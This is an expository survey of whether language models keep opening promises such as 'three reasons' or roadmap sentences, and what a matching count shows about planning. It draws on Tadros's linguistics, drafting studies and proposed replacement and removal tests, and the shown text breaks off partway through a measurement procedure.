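# Roadmap sentences, tables of contents and announced list lengths in text written by language models

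## What an opening promise commits a text to, and why a model writes it first

An opening promise is a statement early in a text that commits the text to a later structure. It can be a number of points ("there are three reasons"), a sentence that lists the sections to come, or a table of contents. A human author can write the promise after the body, but a language model normally writes it first. This raises the questions of how often the body matches the promise and whether a match is evidence that the model planned the body.

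The first example in Tadros (1994), *Predictive categories in expository text*, is a kept promise from a 1963 economics textbook by Richard Lipsey. Lipsey writes, "Two problems arise in this case," and gives them in the next two sentences, which begin with "First" and "Second". The first problem is that as long as economists have no independent indicator of a change in tastes, they can blame any awkward result on such a change. The second is that the theory admits demand curves which slope upwards. A promise would be broken if a memo opened with "The library should open on Sundays for three reasons" but gave only two, that students need the desks and that the staff have agreed to the shift, before closing with thanks to the committee. The memo's announced count, the exact number it gives for items still to follow, is three, while its delivered count, the number of distinct items it then supplies,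 is two.

### Prediction as a commitment

The linguist Tadros uses "prediction" to mean a writer's commitment, at one point in the text, to a later act of discourse, signalled overtly in the wording. Other researchers had used the word for a reader's guesses about what comes next, based on common sense and knowledge of the subject. Tadros doesn't count an expectation as a prediction unless the text signals it, however sure the reader may feel. She designed the model in 1981 on a single economics textbook and later extended it to texts in law, stylistics and linguistics. Each prediction has a predictive member, which carries the signal, and a predicted member, which fulfils it. For example, "Two problems arise" is a predictive member, and each of the two sentences that then describe the problems is a predicted member.

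Her six categories are enumeration, advance labelling, reporting, recapitulation, hypotheticality and question. Most of them have little to do with a document's layout. Under reporting, for instance, a writer who attributes an opinion to someone else is committed to evaluating it. Only enumeration and advance labelling matter here.

Enumeration covers the announced count. Tadros gives three criteria for recognising its predictive member:

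1. A plural subject and a verb that needs a complement, followed by a colon ("The major points are:"), or a main clause followed by a word that opens a subordinate clause ("This is possible under conditions when:").
2. "The following" or "as follows", together with a plural noun.
3. A numeral together with a noun from a class she calls enumerables, provided that the information is new in its context ("three distinct though related senses").

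She calls each of the three criteria both necessary and sufficient, which cannot be literally true of alternatives. In practice, each criterion defines its own type of enumeration.

"There are three reasons" falls under the third criterion, which has two conditions. The noun must be an enumerable, such as "reasons", "advantages", "problems" or "stages", which refers primarily to stretches of text, so "Three women came in" commits the writer to nothing. The information must also be new, so "There are three reasons for" is a prediction but "The three reasons mentioned above" is not. Meurer's *Roles of Prediction as a Parameter of Text Organisation* applies the categories to a self-help book about anger. The book lists three thoughts that bring on depression, marks them (a), (b) and (c), and only then adds that these are "the three ways" to get depressed. A program that searched for number words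 next to plural nouns would mistake this for an opening promise.

The items in the predicted member can be hard to count. Tadros requires that "a reason signalled must be a reason given", and lists layout, numbering, words like "first" and "second", repeated vocabulary and parallel grammar as devices that help a reader find the items. Writers use these devices unevenly. Her example from Chomsky and Halle's *The Sound Pattern of English* announces two categories of linguistic universals, then introduces one with "first of all" and the other with "in addition", so a count of ordinal words would find only one. Establishing how many distinct items a text delivers therefore requires reading it.

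### Exact and inexact numerals

A numeral can be exact ("three") or inexact ("several", "a few", "a number of"). Both commit the writer to a list, but the exact numeral is the stronger commitment. Tadros, in a 1985 passage that Meurer quotes, illustrates the difference with barter. A writer who says that barter has "a number of serious drawbacks" may continue with "For example" and give just one, because the phrase signals that an illustration will replace the list. A writer who says "three serious drawbacks" cannot do this, having claimed to know exactly how many there are. Meurer adds a looser form that she does not report from her corpus, the plural noun with no numeral ("for subconscious reasons:"), and suggests that it works much like an inexact numeral.

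An exact number can also set the structure of a long stretch of text. The self-help book announces nine myths about anger, then covers them over nine pages under headings from "Myth No. 1" to "Myth No. 9".

The match rate, the share of opening promises that texts keep, depends on how specific the promises are. A text that promises "several reasons" keeps its promise whether it gives two or six. A writer or model that always said "several" would almost never break a promise. Exact counts are the strictest test, and comparing two models, or a model and a person, means little unless both promise exact numbers about equally often.

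### Roadmap sentences as advance labelling

In advance labelling, the writer names an act of discourse and commits to performing it, as in "Let us distinguish between x and y". Tadros counts a sentence as advance labelling only if it names an act of discourse, the naming looks forward, the act is assigned to the writer and no one else, and the sentence does not itself perform the act.

She has no separate category for the roadmap sentence, the opening promise in prose that names the parts to come, usually in order. But it fits her criteria well, and some of her examples come close to being one. In his economics textbook, Paul Samuelson turns to two topics in a stated order, how national income has fluctuated and how economists try to forecast it. A linguistics book by Sinclair and Coulthard has a section that "begins at the lowest rank and discusses the realisation and recognition of acts".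 The grammatical subject is "this section", but she still treats the act as the writer's, so "Section 2 describes the data and Section 3 reports the results" would count as a pair of labelled acts.

A table of contents does not quite fit the criteria, because they apply to sentences and a contents page has none. Meurer, however, treats even a bare heading as a prediction. His example is "Some harmful consequences of anger", which the book fulfils by giving six consequences. A contents page is a list of such headings, so by his standard it would count as a list of predictions.

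Roadmaps can fail in more ways than counts can. A section may be missing, appear in a different place, or do something other than what the writer announced. Tadros gives an example of the last kind, in which a student says she will compare X and Y but describes each separately and leaves the comparison to the reader.

Tadros defines a prediction as a commitment "the breaking of which will shake the credibility of the text". This is plausible, but she offers no test with readers, so it is a claim about what writers owe and doesn't measure how much a missing third reason damages credibility. She also argues that students who signal three reasons should have to supply three. *On enumerative prose in ESL* (1999) examines samples from twenty essays by Cantonese-speaking first-year students of English in Hong Kong, and reports that most of these writers had considerable difficulty with the constraints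 of enumeration. Since people also break these promises, any failure rate for machine text should be compared with a human one.

### People settle the beginning late

An author who reaches the end of the library memo with only two reasons can easily go back and change "three" to "two" before the committee reads it.

*ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much repair of this sort writers do. It recorded the keystrokes of ten computer science graduate students over four months as they worked on five papers in an online editor. Across the five papers, the students deleted about 53 words for every 100 they added, with single papers ranging from 30 to 68. The study also labelled each edit with one of fifteen intentions. Between the first and last thirds of the projects, sessions spent generating ideas fell from 23 to 11. Sessions spent setting up sections rose from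 13 to 17, moving text and objects from 8 to 29, and cross-referencing from 8 to 18.

The cross-references are the most directly relevant to roadmaps. The students wrote in LaTeX, a typesetting language, where a cross-reference command normally supplies the number in a sentence such as "Section 4 reports the results". A single command also builds the contents page from the headings of the finished body, so the page matches the headings without the human author writing it.

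These data show that a paper's structure is still changing in the last third of the work. If a promise about that structure is correct in the final version, the author wrote it late, corrected it, or happened to guess right. The data don't show how often authors change an announced count, for example from "four" to "three", because none of the fifteen labels isolates introductions, roadmap sentences or announced counts, and the number of sessions is small.

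A text's structure changes during drafting partly because people find out what they have to say by writing it. A writer who has announced three reasons, for example, may discover a fourth while drafting the third and have to change the number. In *Discovery Through Writing*, Baaijen and Galbraith logged keystrokes under two planning conditions and found that discovery was associated with both spontaneous sentence production and revision of the whole text. These two processes had opposite relationships with text quality, so more discovery doesn't necessarily mean a better text.

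*Exploitation and exploration in text evolution* (2023) draws on workshops in which versioning software saved every stage of a text, and reports that writers return to planning less often as they approach the final version. People also differ in how linearly they write. Dux Speltz, Roeser and colleagues followed 30 writers through three argumentative tasks and identified linearity as one of four factors in their behaviour, alongside pausing, revising and reading back.

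People don't necessarily have the whole text in mind before they begin. Roeser, Torrance and Baguley, in *Advance planning in written and spoken sentence production*, ran three experiments, each with 32 people, who described pictures in speech and in writing. Participants took longer to start a sentence that opened with "Peter and the hat" than one that opened with "Peter", which suggests that they prepared the opening phrase as a unit. But the results did not support the idea that they had to retrieve the word "hat" before they started. For longer texts, Roeser and Torrance, in *Flow in mind, flow in fingers*, report that around half of the gaps between keystrokes at word and sentence boundaries last only about 150 milliseconds, which is too short to plan what comes next. They conclude that writers prepare upcoming text "just in time", while they type the current text. These findings concern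 phrases and sentences, and planning for a whole document may work differently. Still, it seems quite possible for a person to type "three reasons" having thought of only two and feeling vaguely confident of finding a third.

The author's advantage, then, is mostly extra time. Roeser and colleagues point out that a listener hears a speaker hesitate, while a writer's pauses usually don't change the text the reader sees. The words also stay in view, so the writer can check them later.

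### Front-to-back generation

A language model in its ordinary mode has very little of this slack. It handles text as tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary; a common word is often one token and a rare word several. The model takes all the tokens so far, including the user's request, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the procedure. For a text of *n* tokens this amounts to

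*P*(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = *P*(x₁) × *P*(x₂ | x₁) × … × *P*(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of one token given everything to its left. This is front-to-back generation: one token at a time, each conditioned on all earlier tokens, with no return to change them.

Suppose a model now writes the library memo. After "The library should open on Sundays for", the probabilities might be 0.5 for "three", 0.2 for "several" and 0.1 for "two", with the rest spread over other words. The program draws "three" before the memo contains any reasons. That word is then part of the input for every later token, and the procedure has no step that could change it to "two". If the model has no good reason left after the second, it can add a weak third, stop at two, or write a sentence admitting the miscount.

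Nothing in the formula rules out a perfect record. A chain of factors like this can express any distribution over texts, including one in which every "three" has exactly three items after it. The difficulty lies in where the choice falls: the model has to settle the number at the point where it has the least text to go on. (A correct count does not by itself prove that the third reason was ready when "three" appeared.)

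If the model had anything ready when it wrote "three", it must have been in the hidden states, because the model's weights, the numbers that training fixes, are the same for every text and could not hold a plan for this particular memo. A model consists of a stack of layers. At each token position, each layer computes a hidden state, a vector of typically thousands of numbers, from the vectors that the layer below has computed for that position and the earlier ones. The top layer's vector at the latest position yields the probabilities for the next token. Later positions draw on the hidden states of earlier ones, so information that the model computed at the word "three" can still have an effect a page later, when the third reason is due.

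The habit of opening with a number comes from training, which has the model predict each token of a text from the tokens before it, then adjusts its weights to make the actual token more probable. Most of this text is finished, though some of it, such as the edit histories of wikis and software, preserves drafting. Lipsey's page contains "Two problems arise", then "First", then "Second". If he had begun with "Three problems" and later struck one out, the page would not show the change. In published prose, the promise therefore comes before the body even when the author settled the body first, and the model has to learn to predict "two" from the preceding paragraph.

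A test by Le and colleagues suggests that a model picks up little of the writing process this way. They showed GPT-5 passages from the unfinished papers and asked which of the fifteen intentions the writer would act on next. It scored 0.41 on weighted F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. Answering "text production" every time would score about 0.42, assuming the test passages had the same mix of labels as the full dataset, where text production makes up 57 per cent. BERT, a much older and smaller model, reached 0.64 after training on the keystroke records. GPT-5 had no such training, so the comparison is uneven. Predicting a writer's next move is also a different skill from writing a sound introduction.

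A model may also reason or write a draft before its visible answer, and then the opening promise is not the first thing it wrote.

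## What a matching count can and cannot show about planning

Let *x* be everything in the model's context just before it writes the number: the request, any reasoning or draft it produced before answering, and the opening words of the memo up to "for". Let *N* be the announced count and *K* the delivered count. The announcement is accurate when *K* = *N*.

A match looks like foresight, but a model can also produce one by choosing a number first and finding the reasons afterwards.

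### The chain-rule argument

The chain rule of probability splits the number and the body into two factors:

*P*(*N*, body | *x*) = *P*(*N* | *x*) × *P*(body | *N*, *x*).

This holds for any collection of documents, whatever order their authors worked in. The first factor is the share of documents beginning with *x* that go on to announce *N*. The second describes how those documents continue. An author may have settled the reasons first and typed the number last, but both factors can still be calculated from the finished documents.

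Now take a model whose two factors equal those of human documents exactly. It draws a number from the first factor and then a body from the second. Its pairs of number and body have the same distribution as the human pairs, so it also has the human match rate:

match rate = Σₙ *P*(*N* = *n* | *x*) × *P*(*K* = *n* | *N* = *n*, *x*).

In an invented example, 60 per cent of human memos with this opening announce three reasons and 40 per cent announce two. Memos that announce three give three 95 per cent of the time, and memos that announce two give two 90 per cent of the time. The human match rate is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.93, and the perfect predictor also scores 93 per cent. To reach that score, the model need not have picked any reasons before it picked the number.

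*Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses that front-to-back order is only one way to factor the probability of a text. The human author's order, with the body first and the number second, factors it as *P*(body | *x*) × *P*(*N* | body, *x*), which gives the same product. The number is then easy, since the author only has to count the reasons and write down the result.

### Why the number is the hard factor

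In the front-to-back order the number is hard, because its probability depends on all the bodies that could follow:

*P*(*N* = *n* | *x*) = Σ *P*(*N* = *n*, body | *x*), summed over every possible body.

Calculating exactly how often "three" is right for the library memo would require checking every body that could follow it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a body of 400 tokens, the number of possible bodies has about 1,880 digits. Much simpler questions run into the same problem. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of finding the probability that a text of fixed length ends in "love", which is intractable for a model that generates text from front to back. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) considers how likely an event is to occur *n* times in the next *k* steps, and notes that exact answers can quickly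 become intractable. When a model writes *N*, it has to estimate roughly this probability, with "a good reason to open on Sundays" as the event.

A trained network estimates the sum rather than computing it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes the network as substituting learned probabilities for the intractable ones. The estimate may be quite good, because the number of reasons to expect depends partly on the topic, the genre and the length of the request, and the network can learn these regularities from examples. Theoretical hardness results don't rule this out. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites a 2021 result by Lin and colleagues that some next-token probabilities need more than polynomial computing resources, but this doesn't show that the probabilities for the number in a library memo are among them.

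*Anticipation in LLMs*, an online essay, argues that people have a rough idea of what they want to say before they type, so a model that predicts their words well would seem to need some anticipation too. Training rewards anticipation at the word that announces how many reasons will follow, because any information about those reasons improves the prediction. But that word is one token among several hundred, and learning to predict the later tokens may do little more to encourage foresight.

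*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) explains how a model could learn to match an announced count without planning the list. In training, the model predicts each token from the real preceding text, a practice called teacher forcing. By the time it reaches the third reason, its input already contains "three", "First" and "Second". It can predict "Third" from those words without having learned to work out the reasons when it announced them. The paper calls such a shortcut a "Clever Hans cheat", after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. Once a model has perfected the shortcut, the later tokens no longer teach it to plan. The paper conjectures that a model trained this way on stories would introduce conflicts arbitrarily and then force contrived resolutions on them. A third reason added only to match an announced "three" would be a similar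 failure.

A model can have a match rate of 100 per cent even if it is poor at estimating how many reasons a topic supports, as long as it always writes the body to fit the number it announced. Its bad estimates lead it to pad the list or leave out good reasons, and the match rate does not measure either problem.

### Three sources of a match

A matching count can come from a prior plan, meaning information about the later text that exists in the model before it announces the number and helps to select that number. (A stricter definition would also require that changing this information changes the text.) It can also come from conformity to the announced number, where the model writes three items because "three" is already in the context. Or the prompt or common knowledge may fix the number. For example, a user may ask for three reasons. Similarly, a text that announces the three branches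 of the United States government and then lists the legislature, the executive and the courts takes both the number and the list from the same well-known fact.

A prior plan can consist of little more than an estimate of length. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a diffusion model, which works on all positions of a text at once over repeated passes. Asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, the model predicted after one pass, with almost complete certainty, that every position beyond the 55th would be empty. The final answer was 50 tokens long, so the model had a good estimate of the length before it had settled the words. A model that writes from front to back could likewise estimate that it will give about three reasons without having chosen any of them.

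There is better evidence that models settle on a topic early. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave eight open-ended prompts, such as one asking for a food and why it is interesting, to a base model and to a version further trained as an assistant. They sampled 50 answers per prompt from each. For all eight prompts, the assistant's answers were concentrated on fewer topics, which G. and Lindsey interpret as a commitment to a topic before the first word of the answer. But a model could settle on a topic without having settled on the points it will make. In an informal study, *Can Transformers Plan in a Single Forward Pass?*, Shirsath (2025) examined whether two small Gemma models consider their bullet points before writing the first one, and found no strong evidence that they do.

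A model might not need special long-range planning to form a useful estimate of the count it announces. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes "pre-caching", where a model computes something now for the benefit of later tokens, from "breadcrumbs", where information useful now also happens to be useful later. An estimate of how many reasons exist is useful immediately because it helps to predict the word "three", so it would count as a prior plan here even if it were only a breadcrumb. Whether an announced count reflects a prior plan therefore depends less on a wider dispute, in which *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes look-ahead in Gemma 2 to breadcrumbs and *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in models with one billion or more parameters.

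This table gives an example of how badly the match rate can rank two models. All its figures are invented, including the number of sound reasons a careful editor could find for each essay.

| Essay topic | Sound reasons available | Model A: announced, delivered | Model B: announced, delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the library on Sundays | 2 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Lower the speed limit by the school | 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
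| Replace the town's buses | 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Move the weekly market | 6 | 3, 3 | 6, 5 |
| Match rate | | 100% | 75% |

Model A always announces three items and supplies three. Its match rate is perfect, but it has no plan specific to the essay, since it would have announced the same number for any topic. It pads the library essay and leaves out four sound reasons in the last two essays. Model B once supplies a different number of items than it announced, but its announced numbers rise with the amount of material, which is much stronger evidence of planning than Model A's perfect match rate.

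A mismatched count doesn't prove that a plan was missing, either. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, asked models that handle both images and text to list every shape in crowded synthetic pictures and then state how many there were of each type. In one picture with 173 shapes, GPT-6.1 listed all 173 correctly and then gave counts that added up to 188. Across 50 pictures, it wrote a perfect list 20 times, and its stated counts were wrong in 19 of those cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a perfect list 39 times, if "diamond" is accepted for "square", and stated wrong counts every time. These lists are far longer than a list of three reasons, and on photographs of about six objects the stated totals stayed close to the lists. Still, the models miscounted complete lists they had just written, so a model with a complete list in its hidden states could presumably miscount that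 too.

### The replacement test

To measure conformity, a tester could change the announced number, *N*, and count the distinct items, *K*, in the text that follows. For example, the tester could take a memo in which the model wrote "three reasons", cut it off just before "three", insert "two", "three" or "four", and let the model continue. After many runs with each number, the tester would calculate the slope, which is the average change in *K* for each extra unit of *N*. A slope of 1 means full conformity to the number, and 0 means none.

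A slope near 1, meaning that the list length follows the number the tester writes, would show that conforming to that number is enough to produce the matches. It wouldn't rule out a prior plan, because the model may have chosen "three" for a good reason and then adapted when the tester wrote "four". If the fourth reason is regularly weak while the first three are strong, the original number probably reflected the material. A slope near 0 would mean that something other than the number word determines the list's length, as one would expect if the tester changed "three branches of government" to "four".

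The tester doesn't have to plant any numbers. The model's hidden states are always the same for a given text *x* before the number, and if the model gives "three" a probability of 0.5 and "two" a probability of 0.1, a random draw determines which one appears. Two memos with the same *x* but different announced numbers therefore differ only by chance up to that point. If the memos with "three" have more items on average than the memos with "two", the number word caused the difference. A prior plan can shift the probabilities of the numbers, but it can't explain why one draw differed from another.

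In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) used essentially this method to study GPT-3.5's final answers. At each position in a response, they took the alternative words to which the model gave a reasonably high probability, sampled new continuations from each, and compared the resulting answers. For one question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the 34th token, after which the probability shifted sharply to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. They suggest that if small, unexpected words can redirect a text like this, the model may be settling the outcome as it writes. Applying the method to announced list lengths would mean counting items instead of comparing answers.

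When the announced number is replaced, the new number should be one the model was likely to write. G. and Lindsey also started some answers for the model, for instance by planting "Haggis is" after a request to think of a food. In all eight domains, the assistant model then spread its probability over more possible words than when the same opening followed a request to describe haggis. They conclude that a model behaves differently after a planted opening than it does naturally. A memo that announces eleven reasons would probably be an even stranger starting point, so "two" and "four" are better replacements.

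The tester also has to sample at random rather than take the most probable token each time. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that if a program always takes the most probable token, restarting it partway through a text reproduces the same ending, whether or not the model had already settled on it. They instead measured the probabilities of a fixed set of possible answers at every token. On simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, a small Qwen model's preference stabilised on average 17 to 31 tokens before its answer became readable, sometimes on a wrong answer. One could track "two", "three" and "four" in the same way before a promise. This would show when the model chose the number, but not whether any reasons lay behind it.

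Nobody appears to have published the replacement test on counts that a model announced unprompted in free text, so for essays it remains a proposal. Shi and colleagues come closest, with lists of objects in images. When they placed a count before the list, the slope of list length against that count was at most 0.004 for GPT-6.1 and Sonnet 5.5 on synthetic pictures. On photographs the slope was 0.17 to 0.20, and for Gemini 3.8 it reached 1.63 on crowded pictures where that model's lists broke down. They had assumed that the count would act as a quota for every model, but they conclude that its effect depends on the model and on how reliably it can enumerate the objects.

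This result is hard to apply to essays because the picture determines the correct list. A model that can identify all 173 shapes gains little from a conflicting count, whereas an essay on the reasons for opening a library has no fixed list to match. Text tasks can produce different results even when a document fixes the items. *Padding to k* (2026) found that stating a count in the prompt moved the length of lists extracted from documents towards that count, whether the lists would otherwise have been longer or shorter.

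### The removal test

To look for a prior plan, a tester could check what the model writes without an announced count. For each of a few hundred prompts, the tester would sample many memos with an announced count and average that count, *N*. The tester would then sample answers to the same prompts that begin directly with a reason, and average the number of items. If the prompts with high announced counts also get long lists when no count is announced, the number reflected something about the body that the model would have written anyway. The model can't be fitting these lists to an announced number, because the second set of answers doesn't contain one.

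Model A from the table would show no such relationship, since its announced count never varies. The tester would have to leave out topics like the branches of government, where common knowledge alone makes the two numbers agree. It is also hard to remove the announced count without changing anything else. An instruction not to state a number changes the request, and blocking the number words may lead the model to write "several", which still announces a rough count. Even a clear positive result would show only that the announced count and the natural count share a cause in the prompt. That cause might be a rough sense of how broad the topic is rather than a list of particular reasons.

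Nobody seems to have published the removal test for announced counts either, but an older experiment made a similar comparison for length. In *Response Length Perception and Sequence Scheduling*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2023) asked models to predict how many words their answer would have and then to write it, for 175 requests. GPT-4's predictions were off by an average of 22 words for the answers that followed them, and by 100 words for answers to the same requests written without a prediction. For Claude, the error rose from 37 to 63 words. For two small Vicuna models it barely changed, going from 94 to 92 words for one and from 123 to 122 for the other.

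Zheng and colleagues infer that the larger models tailored their answers to the stated length, while the small ones almost ignored it. If so, much of GPT-4's apparent foresight was conformity to that length. The remaining error of 100 words doesn't rule out some foresight, because answers to the same request vary in length and the comparison includes no baseline, such as guessing the same length every time. The models are also three years old, and a stated number of words is a looser commitment than a stated number of reasons.

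### A Bayesian account of weak early plans

If the removal test found that announced counts track the material only weakly, one explanation could be that models plan especially badly at the start of an answer. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) offer a theory of this kind in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*. They start from the puzzle that studies of hidden states mostly find information about the next few tokens, although training should in principle teach a model to take whole continuations into account, because exact next-token probabilities are sums over whole continuations.

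Their answer is that the plan changes while the model writes. For a prompt *I* and a possible whole response *s*, within some type of task, they write

*P*(*s* | *I*) ∝ *P*(*I* | *s*) × *P*(*s*).

The prior, *P*(*s*), is how common the response is for that type of task, whatever the prompt. The likelihood, *P*(*I* | *s*), is how well the response accounts for this particular prompt. Yan and colleagues assume that human language differs subtly from the language a model has learned, so a human prompt leaves the likelihood vague and the prior dominates. As the model adds its own text to the context, the likelihood sharpens and the plan shifts towards what the prompt calls for, then stays fairly stable.

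They don't discuss opening promises, but the theory has a clear consequence for such promises. Suppose, with invented figures, that three-reason responses are three times as common as two-reason ones, and that the library prompt suits two. If the early likelihood favours two by only 1.5 to 1, the model still favours "three" by 2 to 1. If the likelihood later rises to 12 to 1, the model would favour "two" by 4 to 1, but by then it has already written "three" in the memo.

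In the first of two experiments, Yan and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B each write 69 sequences of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults, with each sequence starting from a different height. They then fitted regressions to predict later guesses from the hidden states at earlier positions. The predictions became far worse with distance, which fits the earlier findings that models plan only a short way ahead. But when they held the distance at eight tokens, about three guesses ahead, the share of variation explained rose along the sequence, to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1 for Qwen.

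They interpret the rise as a plan becoming settled, but repetition may be a simpler explanation. The program always chose the most probable token, and a long list of numbers produced that way may fall into a repeating pattern, which would make later guesses easy to predict. The prompt asked for independent random guesses, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

The second experiment tested for early bias. The models continued a sequence of 64 numbers drawn from a normal distribution, then received only their own 64 numbers and continued again. The experiment used seven distributions with means from −50 to 50, and 100 runs for each. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the real samples and 9.4 after its own, as the theory predicts. At true means of 30 and −30, however, its first number was significantly further from the truth after its own samples. Qwen's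 differences between the two conditions were not significant at any mean. The average outputs generally drifted towards the right value after a biased start, so the evidence for this drift is stronger than the evidence that self-generated text corrects the bias.

Yan and colleagues say their main limitation is that they tested only sequences of numbers, and free text may not follow the same pattern. G. and Lindsey found that an assistant model settles its topic before the first word, which can still be consistent with Yan and colleagues' results. A model that gives nearly the same food every time has an early plan, but that plan could come mostly from a prior preference for that food, much like a habit of writing "three".

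The removal test could check the theory on essays. A tester would compare memos that announce the count in the first sentence with memos in which the model first writes a paragraph of background. If self-generated text makes the plan more precise, the counts announced later should be closer to the number of reasons the model would naturally give.

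## Opening promises in generated text: how common they are and how they fail

The replacement and removal tests both need texts in which a model announced a number without being asked to. Some readers feel that such texts are everywhere. *Compulsive counting*, an anonymous entry in tropes.fyi's online directory of writing habits, complains that "Claude et al." state the exact number of items before every list, "as if getting the count right were itself the achievement".

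The entry gives six examples and no frequencies, and only four of the six are opening promises by Tadros's criteria. "Four reasons why this will work" clearly qualifies. Of the two that don't, one names four problems before saying there are four, and the other counts joints and beams, which are objects rather than stretches of text. The complaint is decent evidence that readers notice numbers in model prose, but much weaker evidence that announced counts are common, because a reader tired of numbers will probably remember all of these sentences as the same habit.

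### Signposting in model and human essays

Linguists call language that organises a text or addresses its reader "metadiscourse", and several have compared how much of it models and people use. Pham (2026), in *Metadiscourse in ChatGPT-generated and human-written research articles in linguistics*, compared 100 articles from two linguistics journals with 100 that an unspecified version of ChatGPT wrote on the same topics. Frame markers (structural words such as "First", "Second" and "In conclusion") appeared 26.67 times per 10,000 words in the ChatGPT articles and 14.0 times in the human ones.

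ChatGPT used frame markers about twice as often per word, but its articles were much shorter than the human ones. They averaged about 2,300 words, although Pham asked for 5,000 each time, and the human articles averaged about 7,300. An article needs roughly one "In conclusion" however long it is, so short articles will tend to have a higher rate. Counted per article, the human texts had more frame markers, about ten against six. The doubling also isn't specific to frame markers. Every other kind of organising language that Pham counted, including references to outside sources, was about twice as frequent in ChatGPT's articles, and frame markers made up a similar share of the total, 18 per cent for ChatGPT and 19 per cent for people.

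Counting frame markers is also a poor way to count promises. One of the ChatGPT articles says that its motivation comes from "two key considerations" and then gives both, beginning with "First" and "Second". The article keeps its promise, but "First" and "Second" would count as frame markers even if it had never announced a number. Pham puts roadmap phrases such as "in the next section" in a different category, together with phrases that point backwards, such as "as mentioned above".

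Hyland (2026), in *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy*, comes closer to studying roadmap sentences. He reviews five studies he did with Kevin Jiang on 145 ChatGPT essays and 145 essays by British undergraduates, on subjects such as boxing and the lottery. The ChatGPT essays often relied on phrases that label a stage of the essay, such as "this essay will…". The two collections are similar in length, at about 73,000 and 78,000 words, which avoids the main problem with Pham's comparison. But the review gives no rate for these phrases. The prompt also told ChatGPT to write as a competent university student, and teachers often train students to write "this essay will", so the phrases may come partly from the assigned role.

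Other results from the same research don't settle whether models announce structure more than people do. *Rhetorical distinctions* (Jiang and Hyland, 2025) reports in its abstract that ChatGPT uses fewer hedges, boosters and attitude markers than students do, but these express the writer's stance and don't announce structure. Pham also cites work by Jiang and Hyland in which ChatGPT relied heavily on references back to earlier text, while the students used more forward references. That would count against the idea that models announce more, although a forward reference can be as small as the word "this" before the sentence it refers to.

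Most research of this type is also about old models. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) surveyed 44 studies and found that 25 used GPT-3.5 and only nine tried more than one prompt. If excessive counting is specific to recent models, these studies could easily have missed it.

### A taste for threes and for fixed structure

Newer models use more tricolons, or runs of three parallel phrases such as "parsimonious, falsifiable, and empirically grounded", than human writers do. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 argumentative texts by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model texts averaged 7.13 tricolons each, against 3.73 for experts and 4.87 for non-experts. The model texts also had more sentences, so the ratio between models and experts falls from 1.9 per text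 to about 1.7 per sentence.

A tricolon is not an opening promise, because it is over as soon as the reader notices it. Bakhshi also looked for enumeratio, a device much closer to an announced list, and defined it as at least three supporting points with ordinal cues. The example given begins, "Three factors drive the result". Bakhshi found no significant difference in enumeratio between the models and either group of people.

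This is probably the most relevant published comparison for recent models, and it doesn't support the complaint about compulsive counting. But the evidence is weak. The definition excludes lists of two and doesn't require a stated number. The prompt also told the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, which may have left less room for lists. A language model annotated the texts, and Bakhshi did not check its reliability against human coders.

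Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, found a similar regularity in the order of paragraphs. They collected 1,039 human responses to 195 *New York Times* debates and 448 responses from 61 *Boston Review* forums, and had versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax write essays on the same questions. A Gemini model then labelled each paragraph's role, such as thesis, support, concession or proposal.

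The model essays were more likely than the human ones to open with a thesis, move into support and end with a proposal. In the newspaper debates, a proposal came straight after a supporting paragraph 29.4 per cent of the time in model essays and 12.3 per cent in human ones. In the longer *Boston Review* essays, the figures were 17.7 and 7.2 per cent. People more often followed one supporting paragraph with another. When Kim and colleagues asked the models to vary the flow of their arguments as widely as possible, the essays stayed close to the usual order.

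None of the labels records whether an essay announces its structure, and an essay can go from thesis to support to proposal without announcing it. But the results affect how much we can infer when an essay follows its roadmap. A model that nearly always ends with a proposal can safely write "this essay ends with a proposal" before it has a particular proposal ready. Similarly, a model that usually lists three items would find it easy to keep a promise of "three reasons".

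### How to measure the match rate

A short literature search found no figure for how often models keep the opening promises they make unprompted, though a study of something else may report one. Research on generated introductions seems a natural place to look, because roadmaps usually appear there. *Towards AI-Assisted Research Writing* (Garg, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark built from 3,900 conference papers to test five models on writing an introduction from the title, the abstract and details of related work. It scores the introductions on criteria such as citations, narrative quality and consistency with the published introduction, but never compares a roadmap with the paper's sections. The models do not see those sections, so "Section 4 reports the results" would be a guess based on the abstract.

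Research on student writing may contain a human baseline for opening promises. The Hong Kong study of enumeration can't provide one, because it covers learners of English, who are a poor guide to how experienced authors write. A fair comparison would also need separate human figures for first drafts and finished texts, since a model's answer is closer to a first draft.

A direct measurement could work as follows.

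1. **Collect texts.** The tester uses prompts that call for explanation or argument but don't ask for a list or a number. Topics with a well-known count, such as the branches of government, go in a separate group.
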